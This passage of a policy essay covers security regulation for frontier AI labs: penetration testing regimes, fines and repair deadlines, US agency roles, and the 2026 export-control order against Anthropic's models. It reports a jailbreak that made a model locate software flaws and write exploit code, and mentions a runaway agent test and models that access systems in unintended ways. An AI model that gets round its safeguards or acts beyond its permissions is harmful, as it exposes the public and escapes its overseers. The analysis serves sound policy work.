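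The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) counted 469 successful tactics across that year's tests and based its main findings on 13 of them. Many of the weaknesses were basic, including weak passwords, missing software updates, excessive access rights and poor monitoring. The firms' own scores for how well they collect and use information about threats exceeded their targets in every category. Those scores measure something narrower than security, so they don't contradict the test results, but a regulator with only the self-assessments would have had a much more favorable view of the firms' security.

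### Why losing does not bring a fine

| Scheme | If the attackers win | What could bring a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| NRC force-on-force | The plant must correct the weakness; until the 2026 change it also received a low-level finding | Leaving the weakness uncorrected |
| DORA | The firm must submit a repair plan | Breaking the duty to fix what tests reveal, under each country's law |
| CBEST | The firm agrees on a repair plan, which regulators track | CBEST has no penalty of its own, but regulators keep their general powers |

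A weakness that a test exposes might also break another security rule, so these companies do not have complete immunity. But the regulators have deliberately avoided using the test to judge the firm. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials managing a test supervise the same firm at the same time, partly so that the firm treats the test as a chance to learn.

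Fining companies that lose would also encourage them to seek easier tests. If losing cost Calder $140 million, its managers would have good reason to argue for a narrow scope and a short attack. Even without such a fine, the Bank of England's guide requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of leaving vulnerable systems out of the test, warning its security staff or pressing for a positive report. A tough test finds flaws at almost every company, so a regulator that fined every loss would soon face pressure to make its tests easier.

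A penalty for missing the repair deadline avoids most of this, and it can be fairly small. In the earlier example, Calder gained about $190,000 a day by not buying its security upgrade. Once a test has revealed the missing upgrade, regulators know about it, so a fine of $200,000 for each day past the deadline would be enough. If regulators caught only half of such lapses, the fine would have to be nearly $400,000 a day.

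Calder could wait, as it could with a waiver for audit findings, and save up to $210 million over the three years between tests. A repair deadline therefore has to supplement the ordinary fine for lapses that managers already know about.

### What a test for AI labs would need

There is little public evidence about simulated attacks on AI labs. The Hacktron break-in is the best-documented recent case, but nobody had asked the researchers to imitate a particular attacker or try to obtain the model weights. RAND's 2024 study urged labs to hire outside testers who could realistically imitate the attackers that labs face. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would make such tests compulsory for the largest developers.

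A compulsory test would first need an official description of the attacker that labs must be able to stop, like the one for nuclear plants. RAND's security levels offer a starting point. Private testers could imitate fairly closely the criminal groups that SL3 is meant to stop. An SL4 operation would cost up to $10 million, which a leading lab could afford, but private companies lack a state's secret knowledge and methods. Intelligence agencies could advise the testers, much as special forces advise the NRC. The NRC plans to limit the difficulty of its scenarios with a scoring method that the nuclear industry is developing. An AI regulator should write the attacker description itself, because labs would have an obvious interest in a weak one.

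The testers also need something to steal. A dummy copy of the weights, the same size as the real file and under the same protection, would let them complete a theft without putting the model at risk. But a dummy on Calder's restricted servers would test only those servers. The rules should also count it as a success if testers gain the ability to copy real weights stored anywhere else, and require them to stop once they have it. This would have covered the second copy on the ordinary cluster.

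Attacking live systems is risky, as OpenAI's runaway test showed in July 2026. The EU rules require testers to carry insurance, remove their tools afterward and securely delete any passwords they collected. They also let the firm suspend the test if it threatens serious damage. Tests that use AI agents as attackers would need stricter limits, including a reliable way to stop the agents.

One repair deadline would not suit every finding. Calder could delete its second copy within a day, while rebuilding its network monitoring might take a year. Plants regulated by the NRC put temporary protections in place where appropriate while they work on a lasting fix. A lab could similarly have a few days to contain a weakness and an agreed date for the full repair, with daily fines for missing either deadline. The testers should then return to check the repair, since a lab might otherwise meet the deadline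 with a fix that doesn't work.

To keep the findings from attackers, British firms remove technical details from their test reports before regulators receive them, and the regulators publish only anonymous results for the whole sector. Anonymity would work less well for frontier labs, because there are so few that readers could often guess which one had failed. A yearly summary might have to omit any weakness the labs had not yet fixed.

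A frank report could also become evidence against the lab. A safe harbor for audit findings should therefore cover test findings too, as long as the lab meets its repair deadline. If the lab misses the deadline and thieves then use the same weakness, the regulator and the victims should have access to the report.

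## How government agencies help, test and police the labs

A government may know things about a lab's attackers that no private tester could learn. Intelligence agencies can discover an operation by monitoring the attacker, warn the target, and check whether a job applicant has hidden ties to another state. Officials who grant security clearances consult records that ordinary employers cannot see. These checks matter a good deal for labs because states are much better than criminals at getting an agent hired.

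Labs also need help with the technology. The SL5 Task Force aims to let US labs switch to SL5 protection within three to six months of choosing to. Its organizers think labs on the present path will probably not reach that level before AI can automate AI research, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Officials can help a lab keep intruders from stealing its model weights, or they can vet the model by testing what it could do in the wrong hands. Vetting shows how much protection the weights need but does not make them harder to steal. Most of what the US government did about frontier AI in 2026 was vetting.

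### What each agency does

The clearest US offer to help secure the labs is one paragraph of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA works through its AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, strengthening data centers and doing security research that companies could not do alone. They may also include "joint AI red-team exercises", which could mean attacking a lab's network or probing its models.

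Companies may also get technical support similar to what the government gives military suppliers. The NSA offers those suppliers free services, including scans for weaknesses visible from the internet and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites. At Calder, the filter might have interrupted the intruders during the weeks they spent moving the second copy out, if the NSA already knew the addresses they were using. The scans would probably have missed the copy, which sat on an internal cluster.

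The 120 days ended on October 3. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish what they have arranged. It depends on existing budgets and does not entitle any lab to receive help.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, mostly evaluates models. Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to major new models before and after release. Its work sometimes involves security. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws put users at risk rather than OpenAI's model weights, and the company said it had fixed them within one business day.

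The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian networks and publishes warnings about attacks. The FBI investigates intruders and tells victims what it learns, so a lab might first hear of a theft from the FBI. Neither agency specializes in AI labs, but both can help secure them. Both also have some record against state hackers. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits cooperation between companies, the FBI and other agencies with containing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into US phone networks. Officials then shared what they had learned with 80 other countries.

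Britain separates these roles more clearly. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organizations and helps them after serious attacks, but does not regulate them. The AI Security Institute tests AI models. The ICO, the regulator that fined British Airways, penalizes organizations that protect personal data poorly.

### What the plans and defense laws require

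The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 100 policy directives for federal agencies, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's approach to foreign adversaries as constant vigilance through export controls, intellectual property protection and security screening. The plan also recommended that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. NSPM-11 instructed agencies to do much the same, but neither document requires labs to accept help.

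Congress has focused on the AI that the military buys. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it acquires, including model weights, and put them in its contracts. Calder would have to meet them only if it sold to the Pentagon. The House's version of the 2027 act would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That would help the department protect its own systems but do little for a lab that had lost its weights. In June 2025, House members from both parties proposed requiring the NSA to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states, but labs could have ignored its advice.

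### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among its aims, but none of the tasks it sets is specifically about securing labs. The NSA must develop classified tests of how well models can hack and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory license.

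Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's part, because the agency must build its tests whether or not they cooperate (Breaking Defense, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form".

The security conditions in the review process, which include rules on confidentiality and insider risk, protect models in the government's hands. They are necessary because the review creates another place from which models could be stolen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

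The order also created Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. Labs benefit because they use the same software as everyone else.

In early August the White House went over the review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports Americans for Responsible Innovation's argument that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only the companies have read it. There is a decent case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold, but a weaker one for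 keeping the companies' duties secret.

### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

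The accord is mostly about how models behave. Its controls cover dangerous abilities and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor working from that text would examine a test like OpenAI's in July, but might never ask where Calder keeps copies of its weights.

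Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on October 4. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around February 1, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This would give the AI Responsibility Accord some of the enforcement it now lacks.

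Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that members of the task force met the signatories on December 3 and set dates. By December 31 the companies are to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to hold a first board review by then. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies must have the standards they are supposed to be checked against.

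| Measure | Who runs it | Does it secure the lab or vet the model? | Can a lab refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 partnerships | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence agencies, NSA | Secures the lab | Yes |
| CISA and FBI warnings | CISA, FBI | Secures the lab, like any other company | Yes |
| Pentagon contract requirements | Defense Department | Secures AI the military buys | Yes, by not selling to the Pentagon |
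| CAISI testing | Commerce Department | Mostly vets the model | Yes |
| Order 14409's review | NSA, Treasury, CISA | Vets the model | Yes, except for the NSA's own testing program |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Fixes software that labs and others use | Yes |
| September accord | The companies, with the task force following progress | Mostly vets how models behave | Yes |

### A sanction that was not a fine

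On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic responded by switching off both. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license.

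Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries could deploy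 the models.

Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26, Commerce let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests.

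The dispute was about vetting the model for what customers could make it do, and nobody had stolen any weights. But Commerce could presumably use the same tool against a lab with poor security, by requiring a license until the lab had fixed the problems. If Calder's new model earned $200 million a month, 19 days without it would cost the company roughly $127 million, nearly as much as the fine that would have led it to buy its security upgrade.

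Such an order has serious weaknesses as a way to improve security. A fine for a lapse changes a lab's behavior because the lab can avoid the fine by fixing the lapse. Anthropic could not have known how to avoid the June order. According to HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and it came after Anthropic had given officials a preview and worked with them on the risks. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute, through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

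The order also hurt customers. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access. Officials also left themselves open to suspicion about their motives, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Albergotti (2026) raised the possibility of political retribution in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Nothing made public proves retribution, but a process with published criteria would have made the question easier to settle.

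### Why a lab might turn down free help

Suppose the NSA offers Calder free help that would protect its weights just as well as the security upgrade would, saving the company an average of $30 million a year. The NSA's staff would see inside Calder's network, where some other lapse could bring a $140 million fine. If regulators had an even chance of finding that lapse on their own and would certainly hear of it from the NSA, accepting the help would add $70 million to Calder's expected fines, so Calder would refuse. It would be better for Calder to fix the lapse first and then accept, but it could do that only if its managers knew about the lapse.

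A lab that shows the government its defenses could risk losing contracts, even if it faces no fine. NSPM-11 offers labs threat intelligence but also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as targeting AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, but a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon might still hesitate to let Pentagon staff study its defenses.

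The Super Intelligence Force's leadership combines the roles of helping and policing the labs. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson among its leaders. Clayton oversees the agencies that could warn a lab about foreign spies, and Ferguson's agency has sent subpoenas to two labs.

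Apart from the risk of punishment, labs also have reason to be cautious about giving agencies a list of their unfixed weaknesses, because it would be valuable to anyone who hacked the agency. Stone and Satter, in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported on November 27 that the government was already dealing with at least six other recently disclosed incidents. Two were at the FBI, one was at the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, and another affected at least two spy agencies.

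After the June controls, however, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, its threat reports before publication and staff for joint research. Some of this extended earlier work, but the sanction plainly did not end cooperation and may even have increased it. Officials already knew about the problem that caused the dispute, though, so Anthropic had little to gain by staying quiet. The case is weaker evidence of what a lab would do with a weakness nobody else has found. Outside researchers may also have learned from it that a report to officials can lead to a product being taken away from everyone who uses it.

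### When officials knew and the lab did not

A penalty can look unfair if the government knew the attack was coming. Suppose the NSA learned in May that a foreign intelligence service was targeting Calder's contractors but kept quiet to protect its source, and in June the service tricked a contractor and stole the model weights.

A fine for the second copy would still be reasonable, because Calder's rules prohibited it regardless of who attacked, but a fine for failing to stop that particular trick would be much harder to defend. Regulators could judge a lab by the threats it knew about or should have known about, including any that an agency had told it about. Equifax's failure to fix the flaw that led to its breach looked much worse because it had been warned beforehand.

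By itself, though, that rule would put labs that accept warnings at a disadvantage. A lab in an NSPM-11 partnership would receive warnings that an enforcer could later use against it, while a lab that stayed out could plead ignorance. The law could remove the advantage of staying out by treating a lab that declines briefings as if it had received them. Officials would also have to prove what they told the lab and when. An intelligence agency may resist doing so in open court, but a judge could read the classified record in private.

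### Separating the helper from the enforcer

In the US, the NSA, CISA and the FBI mainly help the labs, while attorneys general and the FTC bring cases. The separation between helping and policing is incomplete, since the Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the bureau in charge of export controls. The new regulators proposed in Congress would also be part of the department.

Britain put this separation in writing in a 2023 agreement, under which the NCSC does not pass information from a hacked organization to the ICO without first seeking the organization's consent. The ICO agreed to consider how working with the NCSC could count in a company's favor when calculating a fine. This is close to the arrangement that seems best for labs, in which a company can safely talk to the agency helping it and benefits from doing so.

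Completely separating the agency that helps labs from the one that enforces the rules has a drawback, because an enforcer who knows nothing about current threats cannot judge whether a lab's defenses were adequate. The helping agency can give enforcers general descriptions of attackers' methods without naming the companies that information came from.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law shows

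A legislature can also limit what agencies do with information once they have it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which confusingly shares its initials with the agency CISA, protects companies that voluntarily share technical details of threats and defenses. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the main protections:

- exemption from some antitrust claims, and from liability for monitoring their own systems;
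- exemption of shared information from public-records laws;
- preservation of legal privilege and trade secrets;
- limits on what federal agencies can use the information for.

Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that the statute also prevents federal and state governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement.

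This law protects what companies share about attackers better than what they admit about their own lapses. Calder could use it to report the trick that fooled its contractor and the addresses the intruders used. Admitting that a forbidden second copy had been on a cluster since March would be much less safe. If a state's AI law required Calder to follow its own framework, Calder's lawyers would worry that keeping the copy was not a lawful activity.

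The evidence that these protections increase sharing is mixed. Business groups insist that they do, and their best example is the response to Salt Typhoon. But the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated system fell 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, while the law was in force. The law also lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and the effect on sharing appears to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). That lapse is weak evidence, because it was short and companies could expect Congress to renew the law, as it did.

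Congress keeps renewing the cyber information-sharing law for months at a time. Sen. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a longer extension while he seeks changes to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups say Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections.

The current extension of the cyber sharing law ends on December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's defense bill would extend the law through 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Labs deciding whether to rely on the law's protections have to consider how long those protections will last.

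### Pilots, mistakes and NASA

Aviation has the best-known system for getting people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and told its own airline, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports.

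NASA removes identifying details from reports and alerts the FAA and others to the hazards. The FAA normally waives a fine or suspension for someone who reported within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the person has no violation on record from the previous five years. The FAA can still investigate what it learns from other sources. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Because reporting is voluntary, the figures cannot show how often mistakes happen or how many accidents the program has prevented.

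A similar system could work well for lapses at AI labs. A Calder engineer who noticed the second copy in April could have told a neutral body, which could then have warned every lab to search its research clusters. Under the FAA's conditions, Calder's managers would be good candidates for a waiver, since they had not known about the copy. A waiver could require the lab to delete the copy within days. The researchers who made the copy to avoid a slow interface would have a harder time claiming that their violation was inadvertent.

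The aviation model helps less after a theft, because the FAA's waiver does not cover accidents. It is also much easier to keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands than a lab among a few.

The US would also need to choose a body to play NASA's role. The NSA knows the most about state attackers, but it also tests models for the government and is part of the Pentagon, which has fought with at least one lab. CAISI has the technical staff and no power to fine anyone, but it answers to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter. Labs would have more reason to confide in CAISI if the law barred it from sharing a lab's reports with the rest of the department without that lab's consent.
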